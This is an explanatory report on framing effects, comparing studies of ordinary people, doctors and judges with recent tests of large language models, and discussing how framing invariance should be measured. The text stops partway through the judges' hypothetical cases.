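# Do larger AI models resist framing effects better than human experts?

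## What does framing invariance require, and how is it measured?

A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice caused only by describing the same facts in different words. "Ninety per cent of patients survive" and "ten per cent of patients die" give the same statistic, but people often decide differently depending on which they read. A person or model that makes the same choice however the facts are described has framing invariance. Psychologists have documented framing effects since the early 1980s, first in students and later in doctors, judges and other professionals. Researchers now run the same tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask them for advice.

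The classic test is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs, treating the estimated outcomes as exact. One group read the outcomes in a gain frame, which counts the people saved, and another read them in a loss frame, which counts the dead.

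| | Gain frame (152 people) | Loss frame (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | "400 people will die": 22% chose it |
| Gamble | "1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved"; "2/3 probability that no people will be saved": 28% | "1/3 probability that nobody will die"; "2/3 probability that 600 people will die": 78% |

The rows match because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Some researchers dispute this because "200 saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. The framing gap is the share choosing the sure option under the gain frame minus the share choosing it under the loss frame, which here is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. With two groups of this size, the standard error of the gap is five or six points, so chance does not explain it.

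### Why the gap should be zero

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows no gap between choices made under the two wordings. A rational chooser assigns a utility to each final outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest sum. If u(n) is the utility of n survivors, the sure option is worth u(200) and the gamble is worth ⅓u(600) + ⅔u(0). Neither value changes when the questionnaire describes the outcomes in deaths instead of survivors.

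The theory does not specify the shape of u. Someone who cares most about rescuing the first 200 people will take the sure option, someone else may gamble, and neither has made a mistake. The theory therefore allows either 72% or 22% of a group to choose the sure option, but it does not allow both figures from comparable groups.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) defines invariance as the principle that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. Theorists had already responded to other conflicting findings by weakening rational choice theory, for example by dropping the rule that preferences must not be circular, but they all kept invariance. Most left it unstated because a model that treats options as probability distributions over outcomes doesn't represent how the options are worded.

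Breaking invariance can also cost money. In another problem from the 1981 paper, 150 people made two choices together. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which combine to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so each outcome is $10 better at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to a new group of 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

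### Why prospect theory predicts one anyway

Prospect theory is Tversky and Kahneman's description of how people actually choose. In it, people value changes from a reference point, and the wording can move that point. Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues (2022) explain how this happens in the disease problem in *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*. The word "saved" suggests a starting point of 600 dead, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests a starting point of no deaths, so every death is a loss.

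The value curve flattens in both directions, so the second hundred lives count for less than the first. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, in which a gain of x has value x^0.88 and a loss of x has value −2.25 × x^0.88. They fitted it to gambles for money, so it is only an illustration when applied to lives.

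- Under the gain frame, 200 saved for certain is worth about 106. A third of the value of 600 saved is about 93. The sure option wins.
- Under the loss frame, 400 certain deaths are worth about −438. Two thirds of the value of 600 deaths is about −418. The gamble wins.

The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains. It does not affect the choice here because it multiplies both sides of the second comparison, although popular accounts often use it to explain the framing effect. The bend in the curve is enough to produce the effect. Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which understate moderate and high probabilities and so strengthen the effect. With a straight curve and undistorted probabilities, the two options would tie under either wording.

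This suggests two ways to secure invariance, both of which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1986. One is to value outcomes and probabilities linearly. The other is to translate every description into a single standard form before deciding, which later work on language models calls canonicalization. Human vision does something like this without effort, so a white plate still looks round and white from an angle in dim light. People do not standardize descriptions of choices in this way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the same respondents both versions of the disease problem, many wanted to keep the cautious answer in one and the gamble in the other, even though they also wanted to be consistent.

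Other explanations don't rely on the value curve. In fuzzy-trace theory, as Giuliani and colleagues summarise it, people compare the rough meanings of the options, so they prefer "some people saved" to "perhaps nobody saved", and "perhaps nobody dies" to "some people die". A language model could therefore produce a human-looking gap between frames without having anything like a human attitude to risk.

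### Which comparisons test invariance

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, where people choose between a sure thing and a gamble. Attribute framing instead puts a positive or negative label on one feature of one thing, such as beef that is 80% lean or 20% fat. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2013) told some undergraduates that 70 of 100 patients on a drug had got better, and told others that 30 of 100 had not. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first group gave the drug an average rating of 4.36, and the second group gave it 3.26. The common explanation is that a positive label brings good associations to mind. Prospect theory in its usual form explains little about attribute framing, because nobody is choosing between levels of risk.

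The reflection effect is a reversal of risk attitude when real losses replace real gains. It resembles a framing effect but is not one, because the outcomes themselves differ. In the two-part money problem above, 84% took the sure gain and 13% took the sure loss. A person who gains $240 is better off than one who loses $750, so invariance does not require the same risk attitude in both cases. Even psychologists have confused the two effects. Fagley (1993), in *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects*, corrected an article in which H. Arkes had called framing effects reflection effects.

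A second money problem, from the 1986 paper, shows more exactly what counts as a violation of invariance. One group imagined being $300 richer and then chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another group imagined being $500 richer and then chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Including the starting money, both groups chose between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. Yet 72% took the sure option in the first version and 36% in the second. Because the totals match, this 36-point difference does violate invariance.

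Invariance also covers ordinary paraphrase, where the wording changes but gains are still described as gains, because the facts are the same. But a choice that changes under paraphrase shows a general sensitivity to wording, which may have nothing to do with gains and losses. To separate this sensitivity from framing effects, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models two paraphrases of each scenario in the original frame and a mirrored version with the same facts in the opposite frame.

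Their mirrored versions also help separate the effect of the frame from that of the topic. In the original set, a disease outbreak and a reserve fund always appeared as gains, while storm damage and a wildfire always appeared as losses, so a difference between the two pairs could come from the topic as easily as from the frame. The 198 students in the study saw only the original four scenarios, with the gains first, so only the models' results can separate the effect of the frame from those of topic and order.

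Meta-analysts face the same issue when choosing which experiments to pool. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) excluded experiments that changed the facts, such as the number of workers in danger from a runaway trolley, and required equal expected values under both frames. Equal expected value is a necessary but weak check, because two different options, such as a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $100, can also pass it.

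### Measuring the effect

The framing gap is the simplest measure, but it is easy to read too much into it. If a third of people take the sure option under gains and a tenth under losses, the gap is 23 points even though most people gamble under both frames. A gap near zero can also occur because one option is plainly better, so everybody picks it under both frames and the question barely tests invariance.

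The gap also doesn't show how many people would give different answers to the two frames. In the disease problem, different people read each frame. If each person has a fixed answer to each version, the shares of 72% and 22% are consistent with exactly half the population switching, all in the usual direction. They are equally consistent with 94% switching, 72% in the usual direction and 22% in the other. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis because its author interpreted the difference between two groups' shares as the proportion of people whom the frame had moved.

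Testing both frames on the same subject is easier with a language model, because a researcher can present them in separate conversations, and the model has no memory of the first when it answers the second. Researchers can then also measure the rate of changed recommendations, which is the share of matched prompts on which the model's advice differs between frames. Zhang and colleagues used this measure in a 2026 study of high-stakes advice, which Chandramouli and Gernand summarise. Across seven models, switching between stating a probability as a gain and stating it as a loss changed the category of the recommendation in about a third of matched sets. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were outright reversals. A gap computed only from choices between two options would have missed the changes involving uncertain answers.

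Averages across many questions bring in one more distinction. The signed effect is how far a choice moves in the direction typical of humans, towards the sure option under gains and towards the gamble under losses. McDonald and colleagues score their experiments this way, with negative numbers for the opposite pattern. The magnitude is how far the choice moves in either direction. Take two items:

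- On item 1 the sure option's share is 0.3 higher under gains, so the signed effect is +0.3.
- On item 2 it is 0.3 lower under gains, so the signed effect is −0.3.

The average signed effect is (0.3 − 0.3) / 2 = 0. The average magnitude is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. By the signed measure this model looks perfectly invariant, but its answer to each question depends heavily on the wording. A low signed effect means only that the model lacks a consistent human-like bias.

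### The model's disagreement with itself

Language models normally sample their answers at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Suppose a model picks the sure option 80% of the time under either frame. Its framing gap is zero, but two runs of the same prompt will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and so will one run from each frame. A researcher who asked each version once would therefore record changed advice on about a third of questions, even though the frame had no effect.

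Repeating each prompt shows how often the model's answers change even when the frame stays the same. If the model picks the sure option with probability p under one frame and q under the other, the rate of disagreement across frames exceeds the average rate within frames by exactly (p − q)². This difference is small for most realistic framing gaps, so a gap of 30 percentage points adds only 9 points of disagreement. The raw rate of changed answers therefore means little without the rate for repeated identical prompts.

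Magnitudes have the same weakness, because noise cannot cancel once the signs are removed. Chandramouli and Gernand ran every prompt 30 times. If a model's true share is 50% in both frames, the shares measured from 30 runs per frame will differ by about 10 points on average for a single item. They pooled four topics to get 120 runs per frame, and they called a model steady only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the gap lay within 10 points of zero. This standard guards against the common mistake of treating a failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none.

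### What "larger" means

Scale here means only a language model's number of parameters and its training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, often hundreds of billions of them, which training sets. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Companies often keep these quantities secret for their commercial models, so researchers sometimes have to compare a model with its "mini" version instead.

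Two kinds of further training are separate from scale. Instruction tuning uses examples and ratings of helpful answers to train a model to follow requests. A model that does this and answers without a long reasoning phase is a conversational model. Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out intermediate steps, which produces a reasoning model. The length of the reasoning is a further setting, which users can often change without altering the model's parameters. Chandramouli and Gernand, for instance, switched off the thinking step of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash so that it would answer directly. Newer models tend to differ from older ones in scale, training and reasoning length all at once, so a comparison between generations cannot by itself show that scale caused an improvement.

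### How large the effect is in ordinary people

The 50-point gap found in 1981 is a poor benchmark because it is unusually large. Kühberger reviews a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used problems like the original, in which an average of 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. A later project by DeKay and colleagues varied the topic, numbers, probabilities and layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points.

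Effects in large replications are slightly larger. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave the disease problem to 6,344 people in 36 samples. They dropped the word "Asian" from the description of the disease and substituted the name of each country. Kühberger reports the result as d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. He converts that to shares of roughly 64% and 36%, a difference of 28 percentage points. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of nearly the same size.

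The pooled estimates from published studies are less consistent. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found d = 0.31 for framing in general. When he and Steiger repeated it twenty years later and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive findings, they got 0.52. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments on moral judgements, with 49,564 participants. The effect was d = 0.50 when separate groups read the two frames, and correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.22. For the disease problem itself, the replications deserve more weight because Klein and colleagues counted every sample regardless of its result.

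Evidence on the other types of framing is thinner. Peng and colleagues' drug-rating experiment measured d = 0.64 for attribute framing and 0.52 for a version of the disease problem, with only about 50 people in each group. The only meta-analysis of attribute framing that Kühberger found, which covers food, reported an effect of 0.82 for attitudes and 0.05 for intentions, so a label can change what people think of a product while barely changing what they plan to do. For risky choices like the disease problem, people typically show a gap of 20 to 30 points.

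## How strongly do equivalent descriptions sway doctors?

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) ran the best-known framing experiment on doctors, reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine that they themselves had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy.

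Some read how many patients live and others read how many die. Tversky and Kahneman reprint the figures, which describe 100 patients on each treatment. (Tversky was also an author of the 1982 study.)

| | During treatment | By one year | By five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, survival frame | 90 alive | 68 alive | 34 alive |
| Surgery, mortality frame | 10 dead | 32 dead | 66 dead |
| Radiation, survival frame | 100 alive | 77 alive | 22 alive |
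| Radiation, mortality frame | 0 dead | 23 dead | 78 dead |

Of every 100 patients, 10 die almost immediately if treated with surgery, and none do if treated with radiation. After five years, 34 of the surgery patients are alive, compared with 22 of the radiation patients. Either treatment is a reasonable choice, depending on how much someone values the next few months against the later years, but that person's choice should be the same in both frames.

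In the study by McNeil and colleagues, all three groups found surgery more attractive when the questionnaire named the treatments, when it gave life expectancies instead of these percentages, and when it gave the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. Only the last is a framing effect, because the other two changes add information. Readers who see the word "surgery" can draw on what they already know about operations, and they cannot work out a life expectancy from survival at three dates.

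### Physicians were no steadier than patients

Tversky and Kahneman report that, among more than 500 respondents, 18% chose radiation in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame. The share choosing surgery therefore fell from 82% to 56%, a gap of 26 percentage points. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) gives surgery shares of 75% and 58% for the same study, a gap of 17 points, probably because it pools more versions of the questionnaire.

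The gap was larger among the physicians. According to *Puzzle*, a short article on Statistics.com, 84% of them chose surgery in the survival frame and 50% in the mortality frame, a gap of 34 points. The article calls them surgeons, but McNeil and colleagues describe them only as physicians.

These results show little sign that medical training protects against framing. Tversky and Kahneman say the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians, or for business students who knew statistics, than for clinic patients. But the results don't show that physicians are more susceptible than other people. With 424 physicians spread over four versions of the questionnaire, about 106 answered each, so the 34-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way.

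### Why the survival wording favoured the riskier treatment

The gain frame moved people towards the sure option in the disease problem, but here it moved them towards surgery, which carried a one-in-ten risk of immediate death. Writers who cite the two results as the same pattern have the direction of this one wrong. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981 that physicians showed the usual reversal on the disease problem, so the difference isn't due to the participants being doctors.

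It comes from the structure of the choice. Neither treatment is a sure thing, since most patients die within five years on both. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting immediate deaths from 10 to 0 seems a bigger improvement than raising immediate survival from 90 to 100. The value curve from prospect theory, in which an amount x counts for x^0.88, gives a rough illustration using the first and last columns of the table:

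- In the mortality frame, the 10 immediate deaths count for about 7.6 against surgery. Having 66 deaths instead of 78 at five years counts for about 6.3 in its favour. Radiation wins.
- In the survival frame, having 90 immediate survivors instead of 100 counts for about 5.1 against surgery. Having 34 survivors instead of 22 at five years counts for about 7.1 in its favour. Surgery wins.

As in the disease problem, loss aversion can't change which treatment comes out ahead. Adding the one-year figures with equal weight would put radiation ahead in both frames, but by less in the survival frame, so the predicted direction of the shift would stay the same.

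So the direction in which framing typically shifts people's choices depends on the problem. If a researcher scored every shift towards caution under a gain frame as human-like, these physicians would get a negative score for responding as most people do. A language model that responded to the lung cancer problem in the same way would also get a negative score.

### Did people misread the death figures?

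Macchi and Zulato suggest another explanation, that the mortality wording leads readers to add up cumulative totals. In the original text, 10 of 100 surgery patients will die during treatment, 32 will have died by one year and 66 by five years. Each figure includes the earlier deaths. A reader who takes each number as new deaths will add them up and get 108 deaths among 100 surgery patients and 101 among 100 radiation patients. Surgery then looks worse in the long run as well as the short run. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with the survival figures, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who survived treatment.

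They first repeated the original experiment with 150 students in Milan, 50 each in medicine, statistics and other subjects. The share choosing surgery fell from 81% in the survival frame to 20% in the mortality frame, a far larger drop than in 1982. If each subject group was split evenly between the frames, the reported test statistics imply a gap of 52 points for the medical students, 72 for the statistics students and 60 for the rest. With 25 students per frame in each group, the differences between these gaps could easily be chance. Several students in the mortality frame remarked that the deaths added up to more than 100.

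Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the mortality frame so that readers could add the numbers without counting any death twice. In the new version, 10 die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. Among 180 new students, the gap between frames was 42 points with the original wording (64% versus 22%) and 2 points with the new wording (73% versus 71%). In a third experiment, 430 Italian adults saw only death figures. About half of those who read the original wording said the numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of those who read one of two clearer versions.

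This is good evidence that much of the effect in Milan was due to misreading. People who think surgery kills 108 patients in 100 are not choosing on the same facts as people who read the survival figures correctly, so their changed choice isn't strictly a framing effect. But with 45 students per frame, the 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so a moderate framing effect could remain after the rewriting. Macchi and Zulato also didn't test practising doctors as a group. Physicians read cumulative survival figures as part of their work and should be less likely to add them up, yet the framing swayed physicians in 1982 at least as much as everyone else, so misreading probably doesn't fully explain their choices.

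### A simpler test with doctors and patients

A drug trial with a single outcome avoids the adding-up problem because each treatment has just one number. Researchers in Geneva mailed a description of such a trial to doctors and recently discharged hospital patients, and more than 1,400 doctors and 1,121 patients responded. In the hypothetical trial, a new drug kept more patients alive than the old one but caused more digestive side effects. The researchers randomly varied the wording of the result. The table gives the share who rated the new drug as better than the old one.

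| How the result was worded | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality: 4% with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Relative: mortality reduced by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three together | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The first two rows state the same facts, but describing them in terms of mortality instead of survival raised the drug's approval by 16.5 points among doctors and 15.1 points among patients. The direction fits the lung cancer result, since a fall in mortality from 6 to 4 seems larger than a rise in survival from 94 to 96.

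The researchers had expected doctors to be less affected than patients, but found no significant difference between the two groups under any wording. Among the doctors, the pattern did not vary detectably with age, sex, specialty or place of practice. The two questionnaires differed slightly. The doctors' version named the disease as HIV infection and mentioned statistical significance, which, if anything, should have helped the doctors. A more serious weakness is that only 56% of the doctors returned the survey, and some of those skipped this question.

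Skill with numbers doesn't seem to explain who resists framing effects. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of three simple numerical questions on which 71% of patients at an American clinic got at most one right, compared with 5% of American medical students. If skill with numbers were enough to prevent framing effects, a gap that large should show up in the Geneva results, although the people tested there were different.

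Doctors have also shown a gap of similar size when recommending treatment for someone else. In a vignette about breast cancer, 63.7% of physicians recommended removing the healthy breast as a precaution when the question described a rise in mortality, compared with 45.8% when it described an equal fall in survival. The mortality wording again raised support for intervention, here by about 18 percentage points.

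### Relative risk is a different problem

The largest number in the Geneva table belongs to a comparison that doesn't test framing invariance properly. If p₀ is the risk without a treatment and p₁ the risk with it, there are three common ways to report the benefit:

- The absolute risk reduction is p₀ − p₁.
- The relative risk reduction is (p₀ − p₁) / p₀.
- The number needed to treat is 1 / (p₀ − p₁), the number of patients who must take the treatment for one of them to benefit.

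*Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, an article on how physicians evaluate new treatments, gives the example of a fall in risk from 10% to 5%, which is a relative reduction of 50% and an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points.

A relative risk reduction isn't enough to work out the absolute one. The Geneva drug cut mortality by a third, from 6% to 4%, which saved 2 patients in 100. A drug that cut mortality from 60% to 40% would also reduce it by a third but would save 20 in 100, and one that cut it from 0.06% to 0.04% would save 2 in 10,000. A doctor who hears only the relative figure has to guess the starting risk, and one who responds enthusiastically may have guessed high. Survival and mortality percentages don't have this problem, because subtracting either from 100 gives the other.

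*A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, a protocol for a study of systematic reviews, notes that clinicians are readier to prescribe a drug that halves the relative risk of death than one that cuts it from 2% to 1%, or one that 100 patients must take to prevent one death. The protocol describes these as three presentations of the same effect. The drug's effect is the same in each, but a clinician who reads only "50%" has less information. The absolute reduction and the number needed to treat carry the same information, since 1 / 0.01 = 100, so comparing those two is a fairer test of invariance.

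Leaving out absolute risks is still a serious practical problem. *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics* cites a five-year survey of four leading medical journals in which 68% of the papers gave only relative risks in their abstracts. Doctors who skim these abstracts will often overrate treatments. But the remedy is to supply the absolute risks, and it is sensible for doctors to change their minds when they learn them. In Geneva, doctors' approval of the drug was 25.5 points higher when they were given the relative reduction instead of absolute mortality. The true framing effect, between equivalent descriptions, was only 16.5 points. Any review that pools the two kinds of comparison will exaggerate how much equivalent wording sways doctors.

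### When doctors were not swayed

Some experiments with physicians found no framing effect. For the Purdue University doctoral dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave 190 physicians and 145 psychology students a lung cancer problem based on the 1982 one. Roswarski tried to eliminate the framing effect by giving life expectancies together with the survival or mortality figures. The students still showed the effect but the physicians didn't, and the physicians' choices differed significantly from those of the physicians in the 1982 study.

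This result doesn't establish that experts resist framing once they have fuller information. The students had the same information, so the information can't have been enough by itself, and the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest effect.

The same physicians also answered a question about treating one of two groups of patients. Roswarski found a typical framing effect for patients with haemophilia but none for patients who injected drugs. The physicians' training was the same in both cases, so their resistance to framing in the second case must have come from something about the patients. The wording may matter less when physicians have strong views about a patient.

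In 1995, Christensen, Elstein and colleagues gave physicians and medical students many clinical vignettes instead of one famous problem. They concluded that framing effects may be limited in clinical work. Using many vignettes matters a lot here because researchers tend to reuse a problem that has already produced a large effect.

Showing doctors both descriptions has no predictable effect either. In Geneva, doctors who saw every format answered much like those who saw only mortality. In an earlier experiment with the lung cancer figures and no treatment names, patients who saw both survival and mortality at three dates also chose as if they had seen only mortality. When the figures covered six dates, both patients and physicians preferred the treatment that the survival wording usually favours.

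### From vignettes to real patients

By 1999, twelve published articles had reported randomized trials of how framing affects doctors' opinions or intentions. Seven were about relative and absolute measures of benefit, and only four compared gains with losses. None measured what doctors did in practice. In some of these trials, doctors' experience, their prior opinions of the treatment, and the treatment's cost and potential for harm all reduced the framing effect. Short vignettes mostly leave out these factors, which are present in real cases.

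In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied real cases in which 100 patients and their physicians decided on further therapy for breast cancer. They expected patients who heard negative descriptions to choose more aggressive, nonstandard treatment, but found no significant link between framing and treatment. However, the sample was too small to rule out an effect the size of the one in Geneva. Even if the patients had split evenly between positive and negative descriptions, the margin of error on the difference in their treatment choices would have been about 20 percentage points. The physicians also chose their own words, so they may have described the outcomes differently to patients they thought needed different treatment.

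Research on patients has found a similar effect. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a 2003 review of 40 experiments, found that people were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival as when they read about mortality. The overall figures from McNeil and colleagues give almost the same ratio (82 / 56 = 1.46). But the effect was less convincing in the review's better studies and in its studies of real decisions.

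More recent work on emergency medicine doesn't settle how strongly framing sways doctors. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) reviewed 16 articles and found framing effects reported in three. In one, researchers interviewed ten experienced doctors about giving blood transfusions before patients reach hospital, and saw signs of framing in five of the interviews. The other two articles were a qualitative study of end-of-life decisions and a discussion of treatment for extremely premature babies. Interviews can show that doctors worry about how colleagues present a case, but they can't measure a framing gap, because nobody describes the same patient in two ways and compares the decisions.

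In studies that did make that comparison with survival and mortality figures, the shift among doctors ranged from nothing detectable in Roswarski's lung cancer problem to 34 points in the 1982 study. It was 16.5 points in the Geneva vignette and 18 in the breast cancer vignette. Nearly all of these doctors filled in questionnaires about imaginary patients or imagined that they were ill themselves. Little is known about how much the wording changes the treatment that real patients receive.

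## Do judges, philosophers and intelligence officers resist better, and does experience help?

Judges seem better placed than doctors to resist framing effects. Much of their work is hearing two sides describe the same events differently and deciding what follows from the facts. They also have no personal stake in the cases they decide, and framing tends to affect people less when they choose for others.

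### Advice on settling a lawsuit

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave a settlement problem to federal magistrate judges, who handle a wide range of disputes. The judges imagined a copyright case that was about to go to trial, with $200,000 at stake. The plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $50,000 in legal fees. Half of the judges considered whether the plaintiff should accept $60,000 from the defendant to settle, and the other half considered whether the defendant should pay $140,000.

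Each offer is $10,000 better than the average result of a trial:

- The plaintiff can expect 0.5 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000 from a trial, and the settlement brings $60,000.
- The defendant can expect to pay 0.5 × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000 after a trial, and the settlement costs $140,000.

Forty percent of the judges favoured settling when they advised the plaintiff, but only 25% did when they advised the defendant. With 167 judges, that 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) reports that framing still affected the judges less than other people who had worked through similar problems.

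This result is closer to a reflection effect, although legal scholars usually cite it as a framing effect. The plaintiff will probably come out of the dispute richer and the defendant will certainly come out poorer, so the two groups of judges were advising on different outcomes, and invariance doesn't require them to give the same advice. The direction of the difference is still strange. Winning and losing at trial differ by $200,000 for either party, since the plaintiff ends up $150,000 ahead or $50,000 behind and the defendant ends up $50,000 or $250,000 behind. If the two started equally rich, ordinary caution would usually make the defendant keener to settle, because people can less easily afford a gamble when they are already losing money.

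*Decision making in civil disputes* (Gilliland and Dunn, 2008) separated the effects of frame and legal role by testing every combination of role (plaintiff or defendant) and frame (positive or negative) in a simulated dispute. People given the positive frame were more willing to settle, whichever side they were on. The participants were not judges, but the result suggests that the frame accounted for at least part of the judges' 15 points.

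A question about rent comes closer to testing wording. In a 2009 study, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 38 administrative law judges in New York City whether a system for paying rent was fair. Of those who read about a $50 surcharge for paying by credit card, 47% called the system unfair, compared with 5% of those who read about a $50 discount for paying cash. If the judges split evenly, those figures are nine out of 19 and one out of 19. Tenants would pay the same amounts under both systems if the listed rent were $50 higher in the discount version.

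Local law may explain some of this gap. A New York statute banned card surcharges but allowed cash discounts, so a judge who knew of it had a legal reason to dislike the surcharge. The judges were also giving an opinion about fairness, not a ruling.

### Eight cases, two of them with identical facts

Rachlinski and Wistrich then wrote eight hypothetical cases that called for legal judgements and gave them to 1,186 judges at training conferences. Each judge read one randomly chosen version of a case. Nearly all the judges at the conferences took part, while barely half the doctors replied to the Geneva survey, so these samples should represent the judges who attended better than the Geneva survey represented doctors.

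The eight cases differ a great deal in how closely their two versions match. In the table, those with the closest match come first.

| Case | Gain version | Loss version | What differs besides the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design | 91% approved the sure option | 74% approved it | Nothing |
| Bankruptcy plan | 92% chose the sure plan | 73% chose it | Nothing |
| Salary dispute | 0% called a 5% rise unfair | 45% called a 7% cut unfair | Inflation of 12% or none |
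| Water rights | 87.4% upheld the agency | 75.8% upheld it | Whether the developer had an option to buy the rights or owned them |
| Flooring contract | $10,400 average damages | $8,000 average damages | Why the contractor broke the contract |
| Rare video game | 41% cancelled the sale | 82% cancelled it | Whether the seller undercharged or the buyer overpaid |
| Lost sight | $1.5 million median damages | $2.5 million median damages | Whether the patient was already blind |
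| Age discrimination | 14% found for the plaintiff | 30% found for the plaintiff | Whether the college refused to hire him or fired him |

Rachlinski and Wistrich describe the decisions in all eight cases as "factually and economically identical except for their frame". This is true only of the vaccine and bankruptcy cases, which copy the structure of the disease problem.

In the vaccine case, an outbreak of dengue fever would have killed 600 people. A drug company chose a vaccine that would certainly save 200 over a design with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Relatives of people who died then sued. The judges, federal magistrates and members of the Seventh Circuit's annual conference, said which design had been the appropriate choice. In the bankruptcy case, 113 bankruptcy judges chose between two plans for a failing hardware business. One plan was certain to pay $200,000 of a $600,000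 debt, and the other had a one-in-three chance of paying all of it. The loss version described the same plans by the amount left unpaid.

The frame moved judges about as much as it moved ordinary people, although the gaps in percentage points were smaller. They were 17 points for the vaccine and 18.5 for the bankruptcy plans, compared with 20 to 30 for ordinary people on problems of this kind. More than 90% of the judges took the sure option under the gain frame, and the same change in odds produces a smaller change in percentage points when a share is that close to 100%. The odds of a judge choosing the sure option were 3.8 times as high under the gain frame as under the loss frame in the vaccine case, and 4.1 times as high in the bankruptcy case. The same change in odds as in the vaccine case would take a group from 64% down to about 32%. In the large replication of the disease problem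 by Klein and colleagues, ordinary participants went from roughly 64% to 36%. Judges differed from ordinary people in preferring the sure option more strongly under both descriptions.

A judge might read "$200,000 will be paid for sure" as "at least $200,000", and "$400,000 will remain unpaid" as "at least $400,000". The sure plan would then really be better in the gain version. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that they can't rule out this reading, which is also possible in the disease problem.

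### The other six cases

The salary dispute is nearly a test of invariance. A consultant's contract promised a "fair salary" after the first year, and the company either cut his pay by 7% when there was no inflation or raised it by 5% when inflation was 12%. Rachlinski and Wistrich treat both as a 7% loss of purchasing power. The exact losses are 7% and 6.25% (1.05 / 1.12 = 0.9375), but the difference is too small to explain why nine of 20 judges objected to the cut and none of 20 to the rise. The two cases do differ for a consultant with a fixed mortgage, which is harder to pay after a 7% cut and easier to pay after a 5% rise, whatever happens to other prices. Some of the judges may have had such costs in mind.

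In the water case, a state agency cancelled a property developer's rights during a drought. In one version, the developer had an option to buy the water, for which it had paid nothing. In the other, it had already paid for the rights, and the agency refunded the payment. The developer ended up with its money and no water in both versions. But ownership is a legal fact, and an owner has shown more commitment to a project than someone with a free option. The 12-point gap could reflect either of these differences as well as loss aversion.

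In the flooring case, the contractor walked away from a job either to avoid losing $1,000 or to take other work that paid $1,000 more. These are different facts, so judges can react differently to them without violating invariance. But under contract law, judges should compensate the customer for his loss, which was the same in both versions, and ignore the contractor's motives. If the $2,400 difference is real, which is uncertain (p = 0.06), the judges let their dislike of a greedy contractor affect the damages.

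The remaining three cases changed the facts much more. In one version of one case, a seller sold a rare video game worth $38,000 for $1. In the other version, a buyer paid $38,000 for a common game worth $1. Judges were twice as likely to grant relief to the buyer as to the seller. They may have suspected that a seller who displays a $1 game among expensive ones is trying to deceive buyers, although the materials said that both parties were mistaken.

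In the case about sight, a hospital's negligence gave a patient an eye infection that left him permanently blind. In one version, he had been blind for four years and was about to have his sight restored. In the other, he was about to be treated for a disease that threatened his sight. Rachlinski and Wistrich tried to equalize the harm by giving both patients the same job, knowledge of Braille and depression. Even so, only the second patient went through losing his sight because of the hospital.

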